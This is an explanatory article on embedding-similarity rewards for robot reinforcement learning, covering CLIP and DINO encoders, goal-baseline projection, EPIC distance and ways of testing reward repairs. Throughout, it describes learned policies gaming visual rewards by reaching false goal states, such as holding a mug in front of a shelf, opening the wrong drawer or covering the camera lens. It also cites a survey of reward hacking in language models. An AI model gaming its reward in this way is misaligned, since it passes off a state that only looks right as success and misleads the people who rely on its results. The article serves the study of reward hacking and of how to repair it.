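# Fixes for exploitable embedding-similarity rewards: baseline projection, encoder ensembles, extra views, fine-tuning and success checks

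## How does an embedding-similarity reward work, and what counts as repairing it?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a reward function returns a number for the resulting state. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to increase the total reward over an attempt. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Household tasks have no built-in score, so someone has to write a program that recognises success. If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, that program usually needs the measured positions of the mug and shelf, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

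An embedding-similarity reward replaces that program with a comparison. A person gives the goal as a picture or a sentence. An encoder, a trained network that turns an image or a text into a vector called an embedding, computes one embedding for the goal and one for each new camera image. The reward is how close the image's embedding is to the goal's. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists this method among the ways of using large pretrained models, alongside feedback from a model and rewards written as code.

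An embedding-similarity reward is attractive because specifying a new task takes only one sentence or one photograph. However, the agent earns its reward for states that resemble the goal in the encoder's vector space, and a state can do that without meeting the goal. Such a false goal state scores as high as a true one, or higher. Several remedies exist, and judging them requires knowing where false goal states come from and what evidence would show that one is gone.

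### Encoders and the cosine score

Most text goals are encoded with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space. Training on captioned images pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. After training, the vector for a picture of a kneeling robot should lie near the vector for "a humanoid robot kneeling".

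Meta's DINO models learn from images alone, through self-distillation: one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that sees a different version of the same image. DINO has no text encoder, so it compares images only with other images. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a study of robots that navigate towards a goal image, uses DINOv3 for features that capture the structure of a scene and are robust to changes in viewpoint.

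Some papers call CLIP a vision-language model. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) does so because it defines the term as any model that processes both images and text. When discussing repairs, it is more useful to reserve the term for models that take images and text and answer in words or grades. CLIP is an encoder and outputs only vectors. One repair uses the first kind of model to check the second, which would be hard to describe if both had the same name.

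The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Write $\psi(s)$ for the camera image of state $s$, $\phi$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the goal's embedding. Then

$$R(s) = \frac{\phi(\psi(s)) \cdot g}{\|\phi(\psi(s))\| \, \|g\|}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vector $g$ is the output of CLIP's text encoder for a text goal, or of its image encoder for a goal image. In the experiments of Rocamonde and colleagues, the program computes $g$ once, stores the agent's observations, passes them through CLIP in batches, and gives the cosines to a standard learning algorithm as rewards.

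Robotics has used goal images for longer than CLIP prompts. In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019), a person supplies a picture of the goal from the robot's own perspective, and the robot learns from distances in an embedding space that it learned during unsupervised practice. Value-implicit pre-training (VIP), which *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) summarises, trains a visual representation in which the distance to a goal image can serve as the reward. *Wan-R1* (2026) applies cosine similarity to whole videos. It compares each frame of a generated robot video with the matching frame of a reference recording, using frozen DINOv2 or CLIP embeddings, and adds terms for the order of events and for the last frame. The frozen encoder is itself a trained network with its own blind spots, so the paper's claim that this reward needs no learned judge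 is true only in a narrow sense.

Text goals have a more mixed record. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that the CLIP score of a task prompt gave too little guidance on every task tested, and that goal images from an image-editing model gave a better signal. The goal images were used with a different learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing text with images. But Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid from single sentences and succeeded on five of eight tasks. They compared encoders only on kneeling, which worked only with the largest public CLIP model.

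When the goal is an image, that image itself gets the maximum score of 1, so a false goal state can at best tie with it. A false goal state can still outscore other good outcomes, such as the same mug standing ten centimetres to the left. When the goal is text, nothing in the formula ensures that the image with the highest cosine similarity to "a mug on a shelf" shows a mug on a shelf.

### Where false goal states come from

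Suppose the task is to stand a blue mug upright on the upper of two shelves and let go of it. A camera takes an image of the world's current state, an encoder turns the image into an embedding, and the reward is computed from the cosine similarity between that embedding and the goal's. Other setups can change these steps. A program can render the image instead of a camera, as in chart-to-code training, where a learner has exploited a DINO reward. A planner can also search over embeddings predicted by a world model, without any new image. The mug example needs only the camera and encoder setup, where the reward can go wrong at the camera, at the encoder or in the goal.

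Two different states can produce the same camera image. For example, a mug can appear to rest on the upper shelf when a gripper hidden behind it is holding it up. A robot arm can exploit the same ambiguity by lining up with the camera so that it only seems to touch its object. Improving the encoder can't fix this, because if the two states have the same image, $\psi(s_1) = \psi(s_2)$, every function of the image gives them the same score. The reward needs more information about the state. Rocamonde and colleagues met a mild form of this problem with their humanoid. The simulator's default camera moved with the body, which made some tasks impossible to judge from the image, so they fixed the camera in place and angled it downwards.

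An encoder can give two different images nearly the same embedding. Moving a mug to the lower shelf, for example, can be obvious to a person but barely change the cosine similarity. An encoder is invariant to a change in the input if the change leaves the embedding the same, and encoders have invariances by design. Invariance to viewpoint helps when a robot must recognise a corridor from a new angle. But it may be a problem when the task is to turn a mug's handle to the left, because turning the mug and walking round it produce much the same picture of the mug.

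In the humanoid experiments, the policy for "hands on hips" succeeded in 64% of attempts and the one for "arms crossed" in none. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that both poses look too much like plain standing for CLIP to tell the difference. Success also depended on how the scene was rendered. On the kneeling task, more realistic colours for the body and background raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, and then moving the camera raised it to 100%.

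Finally, the goal can leave out requirements that matter. "A mug on a shelf" fits a mug lying on its side, a red mug, and a mug with half its base over the edge, so even a perfect camera and a perfect encoder would reward all of these. A goal photograph specifies the colour and posture, but it cannot show that the mug will stay put when the arm moves away, and it includes irrelevant details such as the afternoon light and whatever else was on the shelf. In the kneeling experiment, the prompt was "a humanoid robot kneeling", but the written criteria for the human rater required both knees on the floor and ruled out losing balance and kneeling in the air. Rocamonde and colleagues expect better encoders to fix many other problems, but they warn that a reward based on a description with too little information will remain wrong, and that the risk grows with the complexity of the task.

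In all three faults, many different states get the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, builds a general hypothesis on this pattern. It proposes that any evaluator compresses a rich objective into a number, so different behaviours end up with equal scores, and training drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. The hypothesis is broad, and the survey's evidence comes largely from other kinds of reward. Applied to the mug, it implies that if holding the mug in front of the shelf is easier than releasing it without a wobble, and both score the same, training will tend to produce a robot that holds the mug.

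### Closed gaps and moved gaps

A false goal state does no harm until something searches for it. A clumsy controller that copies human demonstrations will leave mugs on the floor, on the table and sometimes on the shelf, and the cosine may track success well over those attempts. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward, the measure of real success, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy did, because the new policy reaches states and actions where the correlation no longer holds.

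A harder search for high scores can go further outside that region. This is called "optimisation pressure", and it applies equally to a planner that tries thousands of action sequences and a learner that trains for millions of steps.

Laidlaw's threshold is lenient for judging repairs. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores video frames against an instruction. Robometer does not compute a cosine between embeddings, but it serves the same purpose and has a comparable weakness. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. If success is the true reward, this was not hacking by Laidlaw's definition, because the policy improved. Yet the policy had also learned a false goal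 state. Control runs that used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer openings about the same, so the fault lay in the visual reward. On a physical robot arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

Suppose the robot has learned to hold the mug in front of the shelf, and the experimenter tries to repair the mug reward by adding a side camera. The experimenter computes the new reward for the old images together with their side views and finds that the held mug now scores badly. Is the gap closed?

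The repair may have closed the gap or only moved it. The gap is closed if the false goal state loses its high score and a fresh search finds no replacement. It has moved if the search finds a different false goal state, such as the mug lying on its side on the upper shelf. That state may have been available all along, but the first robot never visited it because holding the mug scored better or was easier to learn, so nobody has a picture of it to score. Rescoring old failures can therefore show that a repair works on them, but not where the new reward peaks, which is where the next learner will go.

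Testing a repair therefore requires a new round of optimisation against the repaired reward, starting from a policy that has not already converged on a particular behaviour. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) makes the general case for this. Researchers often judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it, but McKinney and colleagues found rewards that passed this test and then failed to train a new policy from scratch. Wang and colleagues object to fixed collections of known exploits for a related reason, because a defence tuned to past exploits can miss new ones. They compare the problem to unknown vulnerabilities in computer security and recommend training models to search for new exploits.

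Luo and colleagues tested their repair properly, by training again from the same initial policy. After each attempt, their program uses the simulator to return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, renders the frames again and has Robometer score them, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earns any reward. In the new training runs, wrong-drawer openings stayed near their initial rate, and success rose by 14.1 points, level with the runs trained on task completion. The rise in success is as important as the first result, because success would probably have lagged behind if the search had merely moved to another false goal state.

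They ran the same test on a second task, in which a robot must stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby. In one placement, training on the original Robometer reward raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. Training on the repaired reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. A control that rendered the frames a second time without resetting any objects still made the failures more frequent, which indicates that the improvement came from the reset.

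Two simpler repairs failed. Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer left wrong-drawer attempts ranked above successes. Cancelling the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moves also penalized successful attempts, because they move the other drawers slightly.

Even a good test shows only that a repair holds against optimisation as strong as the test applied, so a repair that survives light training may fail under stronger optimisation. Under the original Robometer reward, wrong-drawer openings became more common as the policy moved further from its starting point. In a separate experiment, where the optimiser could concentrate on a few high-scoring options, wrong-drawer openings displaced successes altogether, and the success rate fell.

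### Three grades of evidence

Experiments on visual rewards fall into three grades, according to how much freedom the search has to find something wrong.

The weakest evidence comes from scoring fixed images. An experimenter collects pictures of successes and failures, computes the reward for each and checks that successes score higher. This test is easy to run, and a reward that fails it badly is suspect, but the result depends on which failures are in the collection. In Robometer's drawer scores, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, where chance would give 50%. The overall figure was still high because only about one failure in six was of that kind. In the rest, the robot mostly got nowhere, and successes outscored these failures 91% of the time (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

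Fixed images can do better than this if the experimenter asks a more precise question. Luo and colleagues derive one from the mathematics of training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Ideally, such training multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. Under light optimisation, a type of outcome therefore becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average of the attempts it can displace. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were far above the overall average, so both should have become more frequent, and they did. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, including seven where they made the prediction before training. However, somebody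 must name the failure in advance, and the initial policy must already commit it occasionally.

Training with the true reward added gives stronger evidence, but not as strong as it looks. Suppose the held mug has a cosine similarity of 0.30, the standing mug has 0.28, and the simulator adds 1 when the mug's measured position is right. The totals are 0.30 and 1.28, so the robot learns to put the mug down. The visual reward still scores the wrong state higher, but the sum hides this. Such an experiment can show that a visual reward speeds up learning or guides exploration, but not that it resists exploitation, because the true reward already gave the learner a reason to avoid the false goal state.

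Information about the true reward can also leak into training unnoticed. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues removed that rule. With the rule in place, any positive reward would have taught the agent to balance, since balancing prolongs the episode and so earns more reward.

The only direct test of resistance to exploitation is to train on the visual reward alone and use the true reward only to measure the result afterwards. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their humanoid on the CLIP score alone for 10 million steps. For each task they kept the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward over four random seeds, which adds some optimisation pressure, and a person then judged 100 attempts. On five tasks every attempt counted as a success. This is good evidence that, for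 those prompts and that encoder, the search did not end in a false goal state, although the single rater was one of the authors and an attempt passed if the pose was right for half the time. The paper leaves robustness under optimisation pressure to future work.

In a smaller set of experiments, Luo and colleagues also trained on LIV, a cosine-like image–language similarity score computed on the final frame. The set had 20 runs, divided between LIV and Robometer. Training made wrong-object failures more frequent in 11 of them, including runs with each reward.

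### EPIC distance

Training an agent to test a reward takes a lot of compute, and the result can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that a good reward can look bad because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it, and a bad reward can look good because the test environment never exposed the error. If the user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent chooses A and the error stays hidden until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case in a small grid world, where a second goal block distorted a learned reward's outputs but the reward still trained a good policy.

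Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance, compares two reward functions without training anything. It first removes differences that cannot affect the best policy. One can add to any reward a term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which pays the agent for moving to states with a higher value of some function $\Phi$ and charges it for moving back ($\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards), and the best policy stays the same. EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form in which such terms cancel. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

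$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 when two rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance. For a task like the mug, where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere and the visual reward depends only on the current image, the conversion reduces to subtracting an average. Rocamonde and colleagues prove this and then compute EPIC from images that a person has labelled as goal or non-goal. The distance then measures how cleanly the cosine separates goal images from non-goal images. This is a more careful version of scoring fixed images, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

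A reward can have a near-perfect correlation with the true labels and still be exploitable. Suppose that in 5,000 of 10,000 labelled images, the mug stands on the upper shelf, and each of these has a cosine of 0.30. In 4,990 it is somewhere else, with a cosine of 0.20. In the last 10 the gripper holds it in front of the shelf, with a cosine of 0.35. The correlation is about 0.996 and the EPIC distance about 0.05, both excellent, because the last 10 images barely affect measures computed over the whole collection. But the held mug gets the highest score, so a competent learner that can reach that state will stay there and earn no true reward.

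This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The bound is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a number $K$, which must be large enough that $K$ times each transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under the optimal policies for the two rewards. If the learner spends all its time in one state that makes up a ten-thousandth of the collection, $K$ is at least 10,000 and the bound is too loose to be useful. If the state is missing from the collection, no $K$ is large enough, so there is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore useful for false goal states that the collection already covers well, which are the ones an experimenter least needs it for.

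Gleave advises making the coverage broad. For learned rewards, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC then evaluates them on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This objection is weaker for a cosine on single images, which doesn't depend on pairing one state with the next. It is still just as hard to find images of states that no policy has reached yet.

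The kneeling experiments show that a reward's distance from human labels may not reveal whether training on it will succeed. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models and found that the EPIC distance to human labels fell smoothly as model size increased. But the success rate in training was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest, a jump that could not be predicted from the distances. The labelled images also came from policies trained on the largest model's reward, so they cover only the states to which that reward led. A different encoder, or the same one after a repair, may lead a learner to states missing from those images.

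## What does projecting onto the goal-minus-baseline direction remove, and what does it let in?

The CLIP score for "a mug on a shelf" may rise when the mug reaches the shelf, but also when the mug merely fills more of the picture. One remedy is to discount whatever the goal shares with an ordinary view of the scene. In Rocamonde and colleagues' version, called goal-baseline regularization, a person writes a second sentence, the baseline, that describes the scene without the goal achieved. For the kneeling task, the goal was "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline was "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's embedding to the goal's should then represent kneeling, and the reward gives that direction more weight than the rest of the image's embedding.

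The method needs only one extra sentence and almost no extra computation, since the program encodes both texts only once. Its geometry is simple enough to work out on paper which states' rewards it raises or lowers.

### From two sentences to a reward

Scale the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image to length 1, and call them $g$, $b$ and $s$. Let $L$ be the straight line through $b$ and $g$, and let $\text{proj}_L\, s$ be the point on that line closest to $s$. The reward is

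$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2.$$

The projection strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 there is no projection, and the formula reduces to the plain cosine $s \cdot g$ because $s$ and $g$ have length 1. At 1 the program replaces the image's embedding with its nearest point on the line.

To locate that point, write the points of the line as $b + t(g-b)$, so that $t=0$ is the baseline and $t=1$ is the goal. The point nearest to $s$ has

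$$t = \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{\|g-b\|^2}.$$

For vectors of length 1, the numerator equals $1 - b\cdot g + s\cdot g - s\cdot b$ and the denominator equals $2(1-b\cdot g)$. Therefore

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s\cdot g - s\cdot b}{2(1 - b\cdot g)}.$$

An image that is equally similar to both sentences sits halfway along, at $t = 1/2$.

Now let $h$ be the distance from $s$ to the line. A partial projection keeps the nearest point where it is and shrinks the distance from the line to $(1-\alpha)h$. What remains of the gap to $g$ has a part along the line, of length $|1-t|\,\|g-b\|$, and a part at right angles to it. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

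$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-t)^2\,\|g-b\|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 h^2\Big].$$

The experimenter controls only the last term. As $\alpha$ rises, the penalty for distance from the line shrinks, and at $\alpha = 1$ it disappears. The reward then depends on the image only through the difference $s\cdot g - s\cdot b$. It rises with this difference until $t$ reaches 1, then falls as the image overshoots the goal.

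Since $(1-t)^2\|g-b\|^2 + h^2$ is just the squared distance from $s$ to $g$, the formula can also be rearranged into a weighted average of its two extremes:

$$R_\alpha(s) = (1-\alpha)^2\,R_0(s) + \big[1-(1-\alpha)^2\big]\,R_1(s).$$

An intermediate setting therefore mixes the plain cosine with the fully projected reward, and each has its own false goal states. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the plain cosine has a weight of only 0.25, not 0.5.

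### A worked example with three states

Suppose the goal text is "a mug on a shelf", the baseline text is "a mug", and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The robot can reach three states. In the first, the mug stands on the upper shelf. In the second, the gripper holds the mug close to the camera, which raises the image's similarity to both texts. In the third, the arm has swung in front of the camera and the image shows mostly metal casing. This lowers the image's similarity to both texts, but more for "a mug" than for "a mug on a shelf". The similarities below are invented, and the rewards are calculated from them using the formula.

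| State | $s\cdot g$ | $s\cdot b$ | $t$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.65$ | $\alpha=0.8$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.3000 | 0.8158 | 0.9035 | 0.9602 | 0.9878 |
| Mug held up to the camera | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.3300 | 0.8205 | 0.9039 | 0.9578 | 0.9840 |
| Arm across the lens | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.2600 | 0.8103 | 0.9039 | 0.9644 | 0.9938 |

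Under the plain cosine, the mug held up to the camera scores highest. Projection corrects this only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.667. The covered lens scores below the genuine state under the plain cosine but above it once $\alpha$ passes 0.639. The genuine state therefore comes last between 0.639 and 0.667, and no value of $\alpha$ puts it first, so in the terms used for judging repairs, projection has moved the gap.

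If the held-up mug's scores were slightly different, at 0.32 and 0.30, any $\alpha$ between about 0.603 and 0.639 would rank the genuine state first. But an experimenter can find that range only by knowing the scores of the false goal states in advance, and nobody photographs a state like the covered lens until a robot has learned to produce it.

The example also shows how much the projection removes. The image of the mug on the shelf lies 1.17 from the line, while the goal and baseline texts are 0.45 apart. Its plain cosine is 0.70 below 1, and all but 0.012 of that gap comes from its distance off the line. The removed directions contain irrelevant details, such as the afternoon light, but also the evidence that the picture shows a mug at all.

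At $\alpha = 1$, an image can get a perfect score without resembling the goal. Under the plain cosine, an image scores 1 only if its embedding is identical to the goal's, but under full projection every embedding with $s\cdot g - s\cdot b = 1 - b\cdot g$ scores 1. In the example, that includes an image with a cosine of 0.05 to the goal and −0.05 to the baseline, which is almost unrelated to either sentence. The formula doesn't rule out such an image, but whether a robot in a kitchen could ever produce one is an empirical question.

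The projection uses only the embedding, so no value of $\alpha$ can separate two states that share a camera image or an embedding, such as the standing mug and the mug held up by a hidden gripper.

The baseline also affects what the projection rewards. The change from "a mug" to "a mug on a shelf" doesn't involve the mug's orientation. A baseline of "a mug lying on its side on a shelf", paired with a goal that mentions an upright mug, would target orientation, if the encoder captures it. But someone has to anticipate the sideways mug, and even that may not be enough. Subtracting the score for the wrong drawer did not fix the reward that Luo and colleagues studied.

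### Directions in image editing and early robot work

Directions in CLIP's embedding space were used for image editing before they were used as robot rewards. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) retrained an image generator to produce a new kind of picture, such as cats instead of dogs, with CLIP as the only supervision. The first attempt minimised the distance between each generated image and the target text, which amounts to maximising a plain cosine. This produced adversarial solutions, in which small pixel-level changes raised the CLIP score without making the picture look like the target. The generator also tended to collapse towards a single image, because the loss doesn't reward variety.

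Gal and colleagues replaced this with a directional loss. They kept one frozen copy of the generator and trained another, gave both the same random code, and measured how the embedding of the output had changed. Writing $\Delta I$ for that change and $\Delta T$ for the difference between the embeddings of "Cat" and "Dog", the loss is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}.$$

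In their comparison, training with the plain loss consistently failed to produce meaningful images, while the directional loss worked across many targets. The test was severe in one respect, because the optimiser could adjust pixels directly, which a robot can't do. But large changes of shape needed longer training, which destabilised the generator, so they had to limit how many of its layers could change at each step. Part of the success therefore came from that limit and from the frozen copy, which meant that any exploit had to work on many different source images.

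The directional loss also differs from the projected reward in that dividing by $\|\Delta I\|$ penalises change in other directions. If the picture's embedding moves one unit towards "Cat" and three units at right angles to that, the cosine drops to 0.32, but the sideways movement does not affect the fully projected reward. The image-editing results are therefore evidence for a stricter rule than projection at $\alpha = 1$. The stricter rule has a weakness as a robot reward, because the cosine does not depend on how far the embedding has moved. A drawer that has opened a centimetre could score as well as one that is fully open, if the change has the right direction.

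Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, applied the stricter rule to robots. They compared the change from the first camera image to the current one with the change from a "before" picture to an "after" picture, such as a closed and an open microwave. In a simulated kitchen, they used this score to pick out goal images from recorded attempts and checked how many of the 25 highest-scoring images met the goal. With CLIP, 90.8% did when the goal pictures came from the same kitchen, 60.7% when they were photographs from the internet, and 41.9% when they were drawings. Text goals did not work with the CLIP model of that time, even with a starting point subtracted. Only 9.8% of the images met the goal, slightly below the 11.4% that random choice would have given.

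They also trained a policy on the score with internet photographs as goals. It reached 90.8% of expert performance, compared with 80.7% for a policy that only imitated the recordings. But both learned from a fixed set of attempts, so neither could explore states outside it. Cui and colleagues list two limitations that matter for any reward based on visual change. The score is sensitive to the robot arm blocking the view, and they often had to remove the arm from the picture. It also doesn't suit goals defined by an object's position, which would include a mug on the upper rather than the lower shelf.

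*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried a variant that multiplies the two changes without dividing by their lengths:

$$r(s) = (s - s_0)\cdot(g - b),$$

where $s_0$ is the first image of the attempt and $b$ is the text for the opposite action, such as closing the microwave when the task is to open it. The first image stays the same throughout an attempt, so its contribution is a constant. If the image embeddings have length 1, the ranking of states again depends only on $s\cdot g - s\cdot b$. Leaving out one division thus turns the stricter rule into something very close to full projection, and change in unrelated directions becomes free. The experiment used this reward for a preliminary phase of training, followed by fine-tuning on the task of picking up a cup, where it performed reasonably well. A reward can be useful for that purpose even if its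 highest-scoring states are wrong, because the later phase can correct the policy.

### The 2023 experiments

Rocamonde and colleagues first tested the projection on MountainCar, a standard control task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag on a hilltop. The goal text was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and the baseline was "a car in the mountain". They plotted the CLIP reward against the car's position. With the task's usual, very schematic graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was so irregular that it would be hard to learn from. When they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain and also applied the projection, the reward rose towards the flag, and at high values of $\alpha$ its curve resembled the slope of the hill.

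Agents trained on the textured version succeeded every time for most values of $\alpha$. No agent learned the task with the usual graphics, so the projection could not compensate for images that the encoder represents poorly. Neither version had a false goal state for the projection to remove, because the plain reward already peaked near the flag. The projection instead improved the reward along the route to the flag.

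The perfect success rate may also be partly due to the true reward. According to the paper's appendix, the agent received a positive reward for reaching the goal position instead of the episode ending as usual, and a car that reached the goal stayed there. If that bonus was part of training, as the wording suggests, MountainCar tests a visual reward with true reward added. The appendix describes a similar penalty for dropping the pole in CartPole, where the plain reward already peaked with the pole upright and the projection made little difference. CartPole is also an easy case. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) found that a CLIP reward did well on it but struggled in more complex environments.

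For the kneeling humanoid, some projection brought the reward closer to human labels on a set of images, as measured by EPIC distance. The improvement appeared for all four CLIP models and was larger for the smaller ones. Rocamonde and colleagues report that most intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than 0 or 1. One would expect this if the plain cosine and the full projection make different mistakes, since a mixture can then rank more images correctly than either alone.

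However, this test was unlikely to reveal the new states that the projection lets in, because the labelled images cover only states that the largest encoder's reward had led to.

The humanoid's success rates, including its five perfect scores, all come from training at $\alpha = 0$ and owe nothing to projection.

The paper contains one direct test of projection with the CLIP score as the only reward. Rocamonde and colleagues took the three tasks the humanoid had done poorly on ("hands on hips", "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg") and trained new policies with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The results looked about the same at 0.2 as with no projection, and got worse at higher values. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that projection may help small encoders more than large ones, or that it improved the reward too little to change behaviour noticeably. They didn't investigate further because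 of the cost of human evaluation.

The paper suggests that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible, so that one of the three tasks may tell us little. For crossed arms, the choice of baseline may have compounded the encoder's difficulty in telling the pose from ordinary standing. The goal text was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", while the baseline for every task was "a humanoid robot". The direction from baseline to goal therefore includes standing up as well as crossing the arms, so a stronger projection would also strengthen the reward for merely standing. A baseline of "a humanoid robot standing up" would have removed standing from that direction. The paper says further prompt engineering on these tasks brought no major gains but gives no details, so it is unclear whether anyone tried this baseline.

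In *VLM-RM*, a blog post about the work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) mention that in preliminary experiments, some behaviour that looked like reward hacking appeared with smaller CLIP models and disappeared with bigger ones. They call robustness to optimisation pressure the first major open question. Projection also improved the reward's match to human labels most, relative to its starting point, with small encoders. Training the kneeling robot on a small encoder's score with and without projection would test whether projection removes the apparent hacking or changes its form, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

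### Training on a difference of similarities

Other evidence comes from rewards that subtract one similarity from another instead of projecting. They rank states in nearly the same order as projection at $\alpha = 1$. In some experiments with these rewards, the agent never received the true reward.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared each image with the goal text and with a set of "negative" texts describing other tasks in the same environment. They converted the similarities into a probability for the goal,

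$$p = \frac{e^{s\cdot g/\tau}}{\sum_{l} e^{s\cdot l/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the goal and the negatives, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability responds to differences. The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves $p$ unchanged, so a picture gains nothing by being a generally clearer view of the scene. With a single negative text, $p$ depends only on $s\cdot g - s\cdot b$.

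Baumli and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, in a simulated house where they had to find, lift and move objects, and on an emulated Android phone where they had to open apps. The researchers used the simulator's true reward only for measurement. It rose with the visual reward, and within the training budget they never saw it fall while the visual reward kept rising. A systematic gap between the two remained, so the agents did collect some reward for states that were not successes.

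This is better evidence for subtraction than anything in the projection experiments, but the reward differs from a two-sentence projection in ways that probably help. With one baseline, an arm blocking the camera can raise the reward if it lowers the image's similarity to the baseline more than its similarity to the goal. When there are many negatives, the image has to match the goal text clearly better than all of them. The negatives also describe mistakes the agent could make, such as lifting a different object. Since an attempt ends as soon as the reward is 1, the agent gains nothing by pushing the score far beyond the threshold, where the encoder is likely to be least reliable.

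The reward in the driving system *VLM-RL* (2024) is half the image's similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" minus half its similarity to a description of failure, "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The system clips the result to the range from −0.03 to 0, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. At the top of the range, the image is equally similar to both sentences, and everywhere below that it fits the collision sentence better. The usable signal is therefore a difference of at most 0.06 between two cosine similarities, which on its own is weak evidence of whether the road is clear.

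The system combines this signal with others. The stretched value sets a target speed, and the program multiplies the resulting speed score by measures of how well the car keeps to its lane, how it is angled and how steadily it drives, then adds a true reward for completing the task. According to a theorem in the paper, maximising the difference leads to desired behaviour if the embeddings accurately capture what the images and sentences mean. False goal states arise when they don't. Some comparison methods in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) add a rescaled difference of CLIP similarities to the environment's own reward so, like this system, they cannot test the difference by itself.

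*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method on simulated robot-arm tasks with the reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, used without a true reward and with either no projection ($\alpha = 0$) or full projection ($\alpha = 1$). The learner worked from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Such a learner can prefer a false goal state that is already in the recordings but cannot discover a new one, so the comparison provides little evidence about what full projection lets in. There is also no strong evidence that a finished policy depends on the projection. In MARVL, a robot-learning method that takes its direction from images instead of sentences, removing the projection slowed learning but did not reduce final success.

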